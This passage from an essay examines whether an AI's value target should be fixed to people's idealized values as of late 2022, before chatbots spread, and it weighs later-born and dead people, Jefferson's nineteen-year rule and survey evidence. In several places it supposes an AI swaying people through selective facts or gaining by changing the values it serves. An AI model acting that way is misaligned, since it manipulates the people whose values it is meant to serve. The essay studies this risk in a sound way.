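Rosati first argues that what is good for you has to connect with what you care about. For example, someone without empathy might upset her friends by pointing out their faults. Her idealized adviser would have to feel for the friends to understand the harm, but she herself may not care what an empathetic adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate. He has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of him that loves chocolate would.

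The more idealization can change a person, the better it answers the moral-progress objection, but the harder it becomes to say that the result is what that person would want. An adviser who fully understood what enslaved people felt might well have told a planter to free them, and the planter might have dismissed that adviser as a stranger. CEV can accommodate some of this tension because it is a plan for what an AI should do for everybody, and the planter's own good is only part of that. Still, if an AI can give people any amount of empathy they never had or wanted, it hardly matters whether it starts from their values in 2022 or in 2026.

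Rosati also argues that there may be no such adviser. Some choices are between becoming different kinds of person, such as someone who is sympathetically attentive to others or someone who is determinedly obtuse. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows this adviser is hard to imagine but doesn't prove it impossible.

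He also suggests a more modest standard, under which the person would know everything she is capable of knowing, rather than everything about her options. This would make the idealized Ruth easier to recognize as Ruth, but it would also limit moral progress, because a planter incapable of empathy would stay that way.

Gerald Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, proposes counting people's ideals about what kind of person to be among their motivations. A slaveholder who wished he were more compassionate would then have a reason of his own to listen to a compassionate adviser. This proposal is close to Yudkowsky's clause about being more the people we wished we were, and it works only for people who have such a wish.

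Sobel, who defended idealization in 2009, had raised four objections to ideal advisers in 1994. A forum post co-written by the user crazy88 applies them to CEV:

- **Too many voices.** People's outlooks change over time, so each person has many idealized versions, and they may give conflicting advice.
- **Amnesia.** You may have to live some lives in order to judge them, and living one may spoil your judgement of the next. The adviser could forget each life before starting another and get all the memories back at the end. But it might then be unable to judge those lives as they seemed from the inside.
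- **Insanity.** Living many lives and suddenly remembering them all might drive the adviser mad.
- **Better off dead.** An adviser used to near-perfection might find an ordinary life so limited that it recommended death.

The problem of too many voices is another form of the choice between the two Ruths. Sobel thinks picking the adviser from one particular moment is arbitrary. A supporter of the anchor can at least give a reason for choosing the earlier Ruth, which is that chatbots could not yet influence her. But that reason favours the years before 2022 as a whole and does not single out one day on which Ruth happened to be worried about her father.

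The post by crazy88 proposes that the AI simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times and developing in different ways, and that a parliament of some of these versions vote and trade on each question. The anchor could limit the parliament to earlier Ruths, perhaps one from each year between 2018 and 2022. No member would have to live every life, so none would need amnesia. The post concedes that no member could then compare all the lives, and that a randomly chosen parliament might be full of mad people if most possible lives drove people mad.

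The parliament is less helpful against the problem of the adviser who recommends death. A commenter on Arbital suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the real person could gain with enough time and resources. The adviser would then see her as misinformed rather than hopeless. This proposal resembles Norlin's modest standard and has the same drawback.

The post also argues that CEV can tolerate more imperfection than the philosophers' theories can. A theory of what makes something good for a person has to be right in every case, but CEV only has to help an AI find out roughly what people value, well enough to produce a decent place to live. So none of these objections is fatal, although they make it less likely that idealization would find a moral truth far from anything the person now cares about.

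### Telling the people of 2022 about AI

People who "knew more" would have to know about AI. The Ruth of 2022 can't say how an AI should treat her father if she doesn't know what it can do or what chatbots have already done to families like hers. But once the AI tells her about the years after 2022, it may influence her in the ways the anchor was meant to prevent, because the anchor protects only the values and habits of thought she starts with.

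Her teacher would almost certainly be an AI, and it could sway her without lying. It might have a hundred true facts about care homes and time to explain only ten of them properly. Her conclusion could depend on whether it chose ten about lonely residents or ten about exhausted daughters. Supplying facts was also the most persuasive method in the British experiments, so a purely factual lesson isn't necessarily neutral.

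Arbital recognizes part of the danger. It allows an idealized person to consider more arguments only if they aren't "hacking my brain", and gives the example of a rotating pattern of pixels that changes people's minds without giving them a reason. The AI would tell arguments from hacks using conditions that the person would endorse. This is much harder to do for a sympathetic explanation that brings up Ruth's own needs in every paragraph than for spinning pixels, which are easy to identify as a hack.

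It is also hard to decide whether the idealized Ruth should learn how other people's views changed. If most of her friends came to accept care homes between 2022 and 2026, a fully informed Ruth would know that. The cutoff rule stops the AI from using their change of mind as evidence of her values, but it doesn't settle whether the AI may tell her about it. Telling her could sway her, because people often move towards their friends' opinions, but if the AI doesn't tell her, she isn't fully informed. It is probably better to tell her and to explain what researchers know about how chatbots may have contributed, though the AI would have to write that explanation too.

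Designers could make the lessons safer the same way they would handle the order of arguments. Several independently built systems could each teach a different selection of facts to a copy of the earlier Ruth, and the AI would rely only on conclusions that most of the copies reached. Systems with opposite instructions could also argue in front of her. These methods would expose a bias specific to one system, but they would do less about a bias the systems shared, such as the push towards personal concerns that Rahman and colleagues found.

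Living with chatbots is also a new arrangement of the kind Anderson has in mind. In 2022, Ruth had probably never wondered whether it was all right for her father to spend his days talking to a machine that was always patient with him. By 2026, some families have tried it and may have learned things nobody could have told them beforehand. On questions about AI, the anchor therefore excludes the experience of the people who know most about the subject, because AI has also influenced them most.

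### What a few years cost

British opinion on slavery shifted quickly once it began to change. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) recounts how Britain filled with antislavery pamphlets, poems and sermons "within a few short years", and how petitions flooded Parliament. No one could have predicted how fast this happened. A chronology by the Sentience Institute, which studied the movement for lessons about animal farming, dates the Abolition Committee to 1787, the law against the slave trade to 1807 and the law against slavery itself to 1833. A target fixed to people's values in 1785 would have missed nearly all of this change, while one fixed in 1792 would have included the first great wave of public feeling.

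Moving the anchor date by a few years matters less if the values are idealized. Most of what reached the British public about the slave trade between 1785 and 1792 was testimony and argument, and idealizing the values of people in 1785 could have included showing them both. An anchor set in 1785 would have missed only the change that came from other causes, such as seeing neighbours sign a petition or give up sugar.

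No moral change of that size stands out between 2022 and 2026, although a new movement can be hard to recognize in its early years. Idealizing the values of people today also leaves nearly all future moral progress to idealization. If an AI is going to direct a civilization for a thousand years, idealization has to anticipate a thousand years of moral change when it starts from the values of 2026, and 1,004 years when it starts from those of 2022. Anyone who trusts idealization over a thousand years has little reason to object to four more, except on subjects where those four years taught people something unusual, as they may have done about AI.

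The four-year gap will grow, however, because the anchor's date is fixed, and nobody knows when an AI capable of idealizing anyone will exist. If one is first used in 2050, the values of people in 2022 will be 28 years out of date. Over a similar span, Britain went from having no organized movement against the slave trade in 1780 to banning the trade in 1807.

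## People born after the date and people who have died since

By 2050, both the population and its opinions will have changed a great deal. Suppose the cutoff date is 31 December 2022. Ruth's grandson Leo, born that October, is in the anchor, but her granddaughter Maya, born the following March, is not, even though they will grow up in the same town with the same chatbots. Ruth's father is also in the anchor and stays in it after he dies in 2025.

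The United Nations publishes the standard estimates of births and deaths. According to its yearly figures, which Statistics Times (2025) reproduces, about 520 million people were born between the start of 2023 and early December 2026, and about 246 million died. Liu (2024), in *How many children under 5 worldwide?*, projects that 3.251 billion people will be under 25 in 2050. Adding the roughly 320 million people between 25 and 27½ gives about 3.57 billion people born after 2022. The Population Institute (2025) puts the total population that year at 9.6 billion.

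| | Early December 2026 | Mid-2050 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 8.3 billion | 9.6 billion |
| Born after 2022 and alive | About 0.5 billion (6%) | About 3.6 billion (37%) |
| In the 2022 population but since dead | About 0.2 billion (3% of that population) | About 2 billion (25% of that population) |

On the same projections, people born after 2022 become the majority in the early 2060s. An AI that served the people of 2022 and started work next year would leave out only small children. If it started in 2060, it would leave out nearly half of humanity, including everyone under 37.

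Starting from living people, as CEV does, avoids this gap only at first. If the list of members never changes, it will leave out children born later too. Anyone who wants a fixed starting population therefore has to decide what to do about later births, but supporters of the anchor must also account for people born between the anchor date and the start of the process.

### Welfare and a say

Maya may be owed two things. The first is that the AI considers her welfare, including her health, safety and freedom. The second is that her values help shape what the AI aims for.

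In *Legitimate Intergenerational Constitutionalism*, González-Ricoy argues that a constitution may gain legitimacy by protecting the interests of future people. But it can also impose the founders' will on them and so weaken their sovereignty, which he describes as the "ability to live under rules of their own choosing".

An AI could serve Maya's welfare very well and still give her no say. Suppose that at 27 she wants to keep talking to a simulation of Ruth, who has died. All her friends do this with their own grandparents. The idealized people of 2022 find it ghoulish and think it stops the young from grieving properly, so the AI discourages it, gently and with Maya's happiness in mind. She may be just as happy as she would have been otherwise, but she objects that nobody asked her.

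One argument suggests that some later-born people have no complaint. In Part Four of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) pointed out that our choices affect which people come to exist. A powerful AI would change who meets whom and when they have children, so most people born some time after it started would never have existed if its designers had chosen another target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* also quotes Parfit's thought that "what is bad must be bad for someone". If that is right, a man called Sam, born in 2055 with a life worth living, can't say that the choice of the 2022 population made him worse off, because he wouldn't have existed without it.

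This is a problem for claims about welfare, and Parfit took it as a reason to look for moral principles that don't depend on harm to particular people. It weakens Sam's claim to a say much less, because once he is alive, he exists whether the AI consults him or ignores him. It doesn't affect Maya, who was born before the AI started.

### Leaving them out

The simplest policy is to leave out people born later and rely on the people of 2022 to care about them. Most people care about their grandchildren, and idealization would probably widen that concern to other people's grandchildren.

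Arbital relies on this kind of concern to protect animals. It argues that our idealized selves will decide to protect mammals if we ought to, and that giving mammals their own votes could make an error permanent. It accepts that people who want animals protected may have to use some of their influence for that. Under the same rule, Ruth would have to use some of her influence on Maya, leaving less for her other concerns, while someone indifferent to the next generation could use all of his on himself. Ruth also can't pass on wishes that nobody had in 2022, however much she cares about Maya.

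But Arbital includes very young children in their own right rather than relying on other people's concern for them, even though they also can't vote for or against anything. They will be present in the future that the AI shapes, and ignoring powerless people who are alive seems worse than ignoring powerless people who are dead. Their relatives might also take offence if they were left out, and including everyone keeps the boundary simple. All of these reasons except the simple boundary apply to Maya as much as to Leo. Sam isn't alive when the AI starts, so the reason about living people doesn't apply to him, but he will certainly be present in the future.

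A further difficulty is that including infants doesn't settle what their values are. Yudkowsky remarks that the idea that infants are destined to become adult humans is in their genes and their parents, not in a six-month-old's own mind. An AI that extrapolated only that mind might lead the child somewhere no parent would want. He therefore wanted the wishes of humanity as a whole to count, and he imagined a rule that a six-year-old must grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go next.

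This matters for the anchor because about 2 billion of its members, a quarter of the total, were under 15 in 2022. Leo was two months old at the cutoff and had hardly any values, so the argument for choosing 2022, that chatbots had not yet influenced people's values, hardly applies to him. The AI would have to imagine almost his whole upbringing, and if it can do that, it can do the same for his cousin Maya. It is hard to see what could justify giving Leo a say but not Maya, apart from the convenience of having a cutoff.

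### Stand-ins and imagined childhoods

Designers could instead let people who were alive in 2022 represent similar people born later. Someone from Maya's town who was 27 in 2022 might represent Maya as she is in 2050. This requires no guesses about how AI affects children, and it can adjust for where people are being born. Between 2022 and 2023, for example, Nigeria's population grew by about 2% while China's shrank slightly, so giving extra weight to Nigerians alive in 2022 would make the anchor more like the later population.

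Choosing what counts as similar is difficult, because matching by country, religion or income would give different results and rival groups would disagree about which to use. Matching by age also assumes that a 27-year-old wants roughly the same things in any decade. If generations differ because of how they grew up, Maya's stand-in lacks the experiences that would have made her opinion worth asking for.

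A more personal method is for the AI to keep Maya's genes and family, imagine her childhood without chatbots, and idealize the values of the woman she would have become. This treats her as an individual and keeps AI's influence on her out of the target. But the AI would have to invent a lot. Her school would have different lessons, and her mother might have a different job. By 2050 there may be few people her age who grew up without AI to compare her with.

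In a world without AI, Sam's parents might never have met, and then he would not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Parfit's remark about a woman who wonders who she would have been if her parents had married other people, when in fact she would not have existed. To give Sam a say, the AI would have to keep the history of AI in place until his conception and remove it afterwards, creating a history that could not have happened.

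Maya could also object that the woman who gets the vote isn't her, because Maya never was a woman who grew up without AI. Ruth has a milder version of this complaint, since she is represented by the woman she was in 2022.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Jefferson argued in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, that one generation may not bind the next. "The earth belongs in usufruct to the living", he wrote, meaning that the living may use it and enjoy what it produces during their lives. When a man dies, his share goes back to society. If he could leave debts on the land, he might consume several generations' produce in one lifetime. Jefferson reasoned that a generation has no more right to do this than each of its members has, because it is only a collection of them.

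Jefferson then calculated how long a decision may last. Generations don't die all at once, so he used a table by the French naturalist Buffon that gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died. He imagined a society in which that many people are born every year and die at those ages. Half of its people aged 21 or over would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every law and constitution expires after that time, and that enforcing one for longer is an act of force, without right.

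People live longer now. Jefferson's table implied that half of the people of all ages alive at a given time would be dead in 24 years and 8 months. On United Nations projections, half of those alive at the end of 2022 will have died by roughly the early 2070s, a period about twice as long. By Jefferson's reasoning, an AI that served the people of 2022 would lose its authority after some decades.

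He also considered the objection that laws needn't expire because the living can always repeal them. He replied that the power of repeal is weaker than it looks, because factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct it. Maya is worse off than the people he had in mind, because she has no power of repeal under the anchor unless the idealized people of 2022 choose to give her one.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison raised doubts. Nature may give the living the earth in its natural state, he wrote, but the dead improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements owe something for them. He added that some debts benefit people not yet born, such as debts taken on to repel a conquest whose evils would last for generations. Madison thought such obligations fair as long as the living are not charged more than they received.

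If an AI guided by the people of 2022 prevents a nuclear war in 2035, Maya will have benefited greatly. She might reasonably owe some sacrifice in return, perhaps by accepting limits on dangerous technology. But that is far less than giving them permanent authority over what she may aim for. Madison was describing a debt that could be settled, which would be impossible if one generation controlled all later ones.

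His practical objection applies better to AI. He argued that laws that lapse on a known date would produce violent struggles between people who want to renew them and people who want to replace them, and that a country might have no government for a time. If an AI's target expired every 19 years, everyone could prepare for the date, and a company with a popular chatbot could spend the years before it trying to influence the voters.

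Madison's own solution was tacit assent, by which people who don't object to an inherited constitution count as accepting it. He noted that even majority rule needs something like this, since a person born into a society never agreed to be bound by majorities. But silence is evidence of assent only if people can object and objecting might change the outcome. Maya's silence would be very weak evidence of assent if the AI was going to follow the people of 2022 whatever she said.

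More recent theorists disagree over whose constitution it is. In *Sovereignty across living generations*, Gosseries (2025) defends a "serial" view, on which each living generation has authority in its turn, and connects it with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say. On the rival "sequential" view, a constitutional court should represent the whole people across the generations, including the dead and their commitments. Neither view gives special authority to the people who happened to be alive in 2022. Supporters of the anchor might favor the sequential view because it limits what the living can do, but a people that stretches across generations includes Maya and Sam as well as Ruth's father.

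### Admitting people at intervals

Jefferson's letter suggests a compromise of starting with the people of 2022 and periodically admitting new members. In *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, Agmon finds that if citizens renew their constitution by a vote every 19 years, as Jefferson planned, those who reach voting age just after a vote still live under laws they never accepted, and so do those who never agreed to let a majority bind them. Periodically admitting new members has the same fault.

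About 132 million people are born each year, so roughly 2.5 billion would be born during a 19-year interval between admissions. If members also had to be at least 18, someone who just missed one admission would be almost 37 at the next. Admitting people every year would shorten the wait, but the membership would then change nearly as quickly as the population does.

A more serious problem is that everyone admitted would have grown up with AI. If children will later be admitted, an AI that teaches them can again gain by changing the values it serves, as in Bob's case, and children are much easier to influence. The AI might even gain by affecting who is born. In a comment on the Arbital page, an imaginary woman called Evelyn, who has many children, argues for giving weight to future generations. Regular admission would give every movement a reason to seek more weight by having many children.

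One protection is to let existing members examine how newcomers acquired their values. A young woman who learned at school to distrust her parents' prejudices would pass. Another woman, whose chatbot had praised her for ten years whenever she agreed with its developer, might still be admitted, but the AI could idealize her values with that influence removed.

### Letting the first members decide

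Another option is for the first members, once idealized, to decide whom else to admit, as Yudkowsky proposed for chimpanzees. The designers then don't have to decide Maya's case themselves, and the members can draw on whatever they have learned through idealization about AI's effects on children. Yudkowsky generally preferred collective starting points because a collective can later choose to hand decisions over to individuals, while a system that starts by fixing everyone's separate rights leaves no way to revise that choice. A similar argument supports starting with fewer members, since it is easier to admit people later than to take away a vote they already have.

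The danger is that people who hold all the votes may decide to keep them. Yudkowsky admitted that nothing in his design stops 80% of humanity from voting to exclude the other 20%, and he thought that tinkering with it to prevent this could do more harm. People born later would be in a weaker position than that 20%, who can at least vote.

Arbital describes a safeguard against selfish majorities. If the people who contributed to the project would, on reflection, reject what everyone's idealized wishes produce, the AI runs the extrapolation again, leaving out the parts of people's thinking that would ignore everyone else's wishes and welfare if given unchecked power. Some members of the anchor would shut Maya out purely because they could. The safeguard would work against them, but not against members who sincerely worried that AI had shaped her, who might be the majority.

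Besides excluding later people, the first members could bind them permanently. Yudkowsky guesses that idealized humanity will adopt a bill of rights that holds for every later system, even if people change their minds. Jefferson thought no society could make a perpetual law, and this bill of rights would be a perpetual law that nobody could break. Maya would presumably be glad of a permanent ban on slavery, but she might not want a permanent ban on talking to simulated grandparents.

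A designer could reduce these risks by reversing Arbital's rule for the dead, who stay out unless a supermajority lets them in. Each person born later would join at a certain age unless a supermajority of existing members found a specific reason against it. The anchor would still lose some of its protection from AI influence, but anyone who wanted to exclude these people, who will have to live with the result, would have to make the case. Of the five options, this seems the easiest to defend to Maya.

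### How replacement changes a society's values

Leaving later-born people out can also make the target worse by the standards of the people who remain in it. A society's average opinion can change because people change their minds, or through what sociologists call cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with other views take their place. The idealization in the anchor works by changing minds, so it may miss a change that normally happens by replacement.

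In a population of constant size, the two parts are easy to separate. Let $s$ be the share of the population that dies and is replaced between two surveys. The people who are there both times, the stayers, move from an average of $m_0$ to $m_1$. Those who die had an average of $l$, and the newcomers have an average of $n$. The total change is

$$\Delta = (1-s)(m_1 - m_0) + s\,(n - l)$$

where the first term comes from people changing their minds and the second from replacement. Here are two imaginary countries in which acceptance of care homes rises from 44% to 58.8% over a generation. In both, 30% of the population is replaced, half of the stayers accept care homes at the start, and so do 30% of those who die.

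| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers who accept care homes at the end | 54% | 66% |
| Newcomers who accept care homes | 70% | 42% |
| Rise from people changing their minds | 2.8 points | 11.2 points |
| Rise from replacement | 12.0 points | 3.6 points |

National averages alone don't show the difference between these countries. Idealizing Country B's original population would plausibly reproduce most of the change, because most of it came from people who were already there changing their values. This is less plausible in Country A, where the original population's values hardly changed over the generation they actually lived through.

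Both patterns occur. In *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010* (2012), Dawn Baunach found that most of the rise in support for same-sex marriage came from people changing their minds. Same-sex marriage may be unusual, however. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey examined 183 attitudes and behaviours in a repeated American survey of the same people. Most of the changes they saw were short-lived or were measurement errors. The overall pattern was more consistent with people's outlooks settling early in life than with people continuing to update them. Lasting change was somewhat more common among the young and on prominent public issues.

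This complicates the anchor's second step, which describes the kinds of things that changed people's minds. If few adults of 2022 made lasting changes to their views, the AI would have few examples to learn from and might conclude that almost nothing could change their minds. But idealization is meant to go much further than ordinary life, and Kiley and Vaisey's respondents had only a few years of jobs, news and family arguments. A man who never reconsidered his view of divorce may never have met a reason to.

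Some values change between generations without anyone being persuaded. Many people who grow up with friends of another religion never acquire their grandparents' suspicion of it. A grandfather may know every relevant fact and agree that his suspicion is groundless, yet still feel it. If he wishes he didn't, Yudkowsky's clause about being more the people we wished we were lets the AI remove it. Otherwise the suspicion, which in real life would have died with him, stays in the target.

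Replacement does not guarantee improvement. Newcomers may have better views, or they may only have had a different upbringing, which since 2022 has increasingly included chatbots. A forecast from cohort replacement would count both kinds of change. The anchor risks losing those changes that the people of 2022 would have welcomed in their grandchildren.

There may be a way to recover some of it without giving later-born people votes. Under the clause about growing up farther together, the AI already has to imagine the people of 2022 living through a long history together. In that history they would have children, who would argue with them. Leo's mother might become more tolerant because her imagined teenage son found her embarrassing. The imagined children would influence the members without being members themselves. But the AI would be inventing these children, and it could get almost any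 answer by inventing the right ones.

### What the anchor owes the dead

Ruth's father would have a say under the anchor, but a CEV that started today would exclude him, as it would Szilard. Unlike Szilard, people who have died since 2022 were alive on the date that the anchor makes authoritative, so excluding them needs a reason.

There are reasons to keep people in the anchor after they die. Ruth's father knew what it was like to be the parent in the spare room, which neither Ruth nor Leo knows yet. The reason for choosing 2022 applies to his values as much as to anybody's. If death removed people from the anchor, governments could again change the target by deciding who lives.

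One objection to including the dead is that they will never live in the world they help to choose. Jefferson held that they have neither powers nor rights over it. Only 3% of the anchor's members have died so far, so the objection is mostly one of principle for now. By 2050, however, about 2 billion dead people would have a say, while some 3.6 billion living people would have none. Many of the dead would have wanted their grandchildren to decide instead, and idealization could take account of that, but the living would then have a say only because the dead wanted them to.

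Removing members as they die also leads to an odd result. The anchor would shrink every year, leaving mostly those who were youngest in 2022. By 2100 the survivors would all be at least 77, and nearly all of them would have been children or teenagers at the cutoff. The AI would be directing the world by the idealized values of people like Leo, who was a young infant at the end of 2022.

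## Which date to choose, and what evidence survives from before it

The cutoff that separates Leo from Maya, 31 December 2022, falls a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. That gap hardly matters, since few people can have changed their values so soon. But choosing a date several years earlier or later could make a great difference, both to what people valued and to how much anyone can still find out about them.

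### Candidate dates

The release of ChatGPT is a convenient marker because chatbot use grew so fast afterwards. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts the number at 1.2 billion in September 2026. That is a rise from about one person in 80 to one in seven. In the United States, around half of adults now use chatbots and 24% use them daily, according to Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*

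Someone who worries about recommender algorithms would want an earlier date, but no single year stands out. In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that kept people watching, and TikTok, which picks nearly everything its users see, reached the United States in 2018. A 2010 cutoff would precede most of this, but it would also leave out everyone now under about 16. Idealization would then have to reproduce another 12 years of moral change, including much of the rise in support for same-sex marriage.

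There is also less reason to worry here that an AI has shaped the standard developers use to judge it. The algorithm that chose Ruth's videos in 2015 gained nothing from how she would rate a chatbot ten years later, so its influence on her was more like television's.

A third possibility is to give each country its own date, such as the day when weekly chatbot use first reached 5% of its adults. This would let researchers use later evidence from places where chatbots spread slowly. But a child born in 2024 in one of those places would be in the anchor, while Maya, born in March 2023, would not. Chatbots can also influence people who never use them, through what those people read. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the share of web pages without any English that contained AI-written or AI-edited text rose by about 7 percentage points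 between February 2023 and January 2025. Governments would also have a reason to dispute the adoption figures if a different date suited them better.

Late November 2022 seems the best of these choices for a single worldwide date, because it is easy to verify and excludes fewer people than any earlier date.

### Accidents of the date

The date also falls near the end of a pandemic. When Ruth said in early 2022 that it was wrong to put her father in a care home, she may have been thinking of the previous two years, when many homes shut out visitors and the virus killed large numbers of residents. Through idealization she can learn that visiting has resumed, but she may keep a dread of care homes that she would never have felt in 2019.

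Whichever year is chosen, recent events will have influenced some people's values. A date in 2019 avoids the pandemic but falls during Britain's argument over leaving the European Union, and a date in 2010 falls just after a financial crisis in much of the world. Moving the date by even a few years can matter, since some American attitudes reversed direction between 2021 and 2024.

Designers could deal with this by running the idealization from several dates and reporting how the results differ. The list should include the present, because comparing it with the earlier dates would show how much is at stake in the choice between the anchor and living people. Here is what such a report might look like, with invented figures for the percentage of people who would accept each rule on reflection:

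| Rule | 2010 | 2019 | Early 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may force a child to marry | 97 | 97 | 98 | 97 |
| Care homes must always admit visitors | 60 | 61 | 84 | 63 |
| Adult children must help pay for a parent's care | 70 | 62 | 59 | 55 |
| A machine may be a patient's main companion | 21 | 22 | 20 | 58 |

An AI could enforce the ban on forced marriage without anyone having to choose a date. Support for care-home visits jumped, apparently because of the pandemic, so the 2022 figure should get less weight on that question. Support for making children pay falls at every step, mostly before chatbots. The result for machine companions changes only after 2022, and the figures can't show whether people learned something from living with such machines or were merely won over, so the AI should be slow to act on that question. Yudkowsky's rule that an AI should do less when its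 results vary widely would apply to differences between dates as well as to chance differences between Fred's possible futures.

Publishing the list of dates before anyone sees the results would also make it harder for a group to pick the year that favours its views. The evidence from each date would still need to be comparable. If researchers questioned people in person in 2019 and by post in 2021, a difference between the two years' answers might come from the change in method.

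### The last surveys before chatbots

The widest record of what people valued comes from two surveys, the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, held by the German social-science archive GESIS, combines their latest waves. It has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories, or about one in 50,000 of the world's population.

That coverage shrinks if the cutoff is strict. The European Values Study notes that the World Values Survey's final update, in April 2024, added data for India from 2023. A cutoff of November 2022 would exclude the most recent interviews from the world's most populous country and leave researchers with a wave about ten years older. This is the best practical argument for setting the date country by country, because few Indians can have used chatbots regularly so soon after the release. A simpler solution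 is to keep the worldwide date and use the 2023 answers with a warning.

The European Social Survey asks more detailed questions in fewer countries. It includes questions based on Schwartz's theory of values, which Rahman and colleagues also used to measure the effect of a chat, so researchers could compare the two sets of results. Its tenth round covered 32 countries and aimed for the equivalent of 1,500 randomly chosen people in most of them, according to a European Social Survey conference presentation (2022).

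The pandemic disrupted this round. For the first nine rounds, interviewers had visited people in person in every country. In 2020 only Slovenia started fieldwork, and restrictions stopped it about halfway through, according to European Social Survey's *Important update on ESS Round 10 fieldwork*. Ten countries, including Germany, Poland and Spain, switched to questionnaires that people filled in themselves, according to the Danish research centre VIVE. European Social Survey's *Note on ESS Round 10 data releases* (2022) advises caution in comparing those countries with others or with their own earlier rounds. People may answer differently without an interviewer present, and different people may agree to take part.

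The General Social Survey in the United States has repeated many of its questions since 1972. In 2021, 4,032 people answered it, mostly online, and in 2022, 3,544 did. The 2022 round ran from May to December, so its last few weeks came after ChatGPT's release.

| Survey | When people answered | Places | People | Main problem for a 2022 anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, wave 7 | 2017 to 2023 | 66 | 97,220 | India answered after the cutoff |
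| European Values Study, 2017 wave | 2017 to 2021 | 36 | 59,438 | Many answers were several years old by 2022 |
| European Social Survey, round 10 | September 2020 to early 2022 | 32 | Target of 1,500 in most countries | Ten countries changed method |
| General Social Survey, 2021 and 2022 | Late 2020 to December 2022 | 1 | 7,576 | The method changed in the pandemic |

### Web pages and conversations

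Web pages record what people chose to write about, rather than their answers to questions that researchers thought of, and they vastly outnumber surveys. The non-profit Common Crawl has been copying public web pages since 2008. Visokay and colleagues counted 71 of its snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, each containing an average of 1.59 billion pages with a useful amount of text.

The snapshots matter because a page collected in October 2022 can't contain anything written later. On today's web, a page dated 2019 may have changed since then because its owner asked a chatbot to improve it, so anyone who gathers old text there risks including new text.

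Common Crawl collects only pages that anyone can open, and it probably underrepresents sites with paywalls or logins, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* It therefore misses most of what people say to their friends, which is where Ruth would have talked about her father. It also leans heavily towards English. In January 2019, 63% of its usable pages had at least some English.

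Long interviews and oral histories are better for learning why someone held a view. Deliberative polls come closest to idealization. Their organisers ask a random sample of people for their opinions, give them balanced briefing material, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then ask again. In 2019, about 500 American voters discussed subjects such as immigration and health care in this way over a long weekend in Texas, at an event called America in One Room. The before-and-after answers are direct evidence of what changed people's minds without chatbots, which the second step of the proposal calls for. But such events are few, each covers a handful of policies, and a weekend is far shorter than the reflection Yudkowsky imagined.

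### Missing people and missing questions

The World Values Survey aimed to cover 80 countries in its last wave and reached 66, according to its documentation. Even with the European study added, around half the world's countries have no entry. The World Values Survey's rules limit each country's sample to adults who had lived in private households for six months. That leaves out children, prisoners, soldiers in barracks, people sleeping rough, newly arrived refugees and anyone living in a care home. If Ruth's father had already moved into a care home, no interviewer would have asked him what he thought of it.

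The survey also measures the views of small groups less precisely. It aimed for the equivalent of 1,200 randomly chosen people in a typical country, according to the World Values Survey sampling notes. If 600 of them agree with something, the true figure is probably within about 3 percentage points of 50%. But a minority that makes up 2% of the country would supply only 24 of those people, and the margin for them would be about 20 points. An anchor built on these answers would describe majorities well, but its description of many minorities would be guesswork.

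The World Values Survey included a question on whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, so some evidence exists on Ruth's question. It didn't cover what she would do if her father stopped recognizing her, or how many nights of broken sleep she thought duty required. Researchers also had no reason to ask whether a machine should keep him company all day, or whether Maya should be able to talk to a simulation of her dead grandmother. Comparisons across all 92 places have to rely on the joint dataset, which has only 231 variables, compared with 613 in the full World Values Survey.

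### What people remember

Most of the people of 2022 are still alive, so an interviewer could try to fill these gaps by asking Ruth and others what they used to think. But people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they really were.

*Learning from the past?* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in Germany of how well people remember their earlier views. Participants answered questions about the pandemic in 2020, then answered again at the end of 2022 and tried to recall their original answers. Vaccinated people tended to overestimate how worried they had been and how much they had trusted science, while unvaccinated people tended to underestimate both. The errors were largest among people who saw their vaccination status as part of their identity. In a follow-up, paying people for accurate answers reduced the bias, so some of the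 original memory must survive.

Political opinions follow the same pattern. *From Primary to Presidency* followed 602 Americans through the 2016 election and found that their memories of their earlier opinions of the candidates depended strongly on their current opinions. Researchers writing for the School of Social Ecology at the University of California, Irvine, compared how people felt about political events a few days afterwards with how they felt six months later. Those whose feelings had changed most remembered their first reactions least accurately.

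This makes memory least reliable when people's views have changed, which is when the anchor most depends on it. A woman who thought the same about care homes in 2022 and 2026 can describe her earlier view correctly, but asking for her present view would give the same answer. Ruth changed her mind, so she is more likely to misdescribe what she used to think.

Showing Ruth her old answer and asking for her reasons might not help either. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes an experiment in which people filled in a paper survey on moral questions, and a magician's trick secretly reversed two of their answers. When they went back over the survey, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes before. Ruth might similarly make up a reason for her 2022 answer on the spot and believe it.

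People are no better at remembering the views of those around them. *You're probably wrong about how things have changed* (Experimental History) found that older people's judgments of past public opinion were as biased as those of younger people who hadn't lived through it. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general difficulty, which is that researchers can't put new questions to old documents, and living witnesses know what happened next. The researchers experiment with language models trained only on old text as a way around this.

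### AI answers in online surveys

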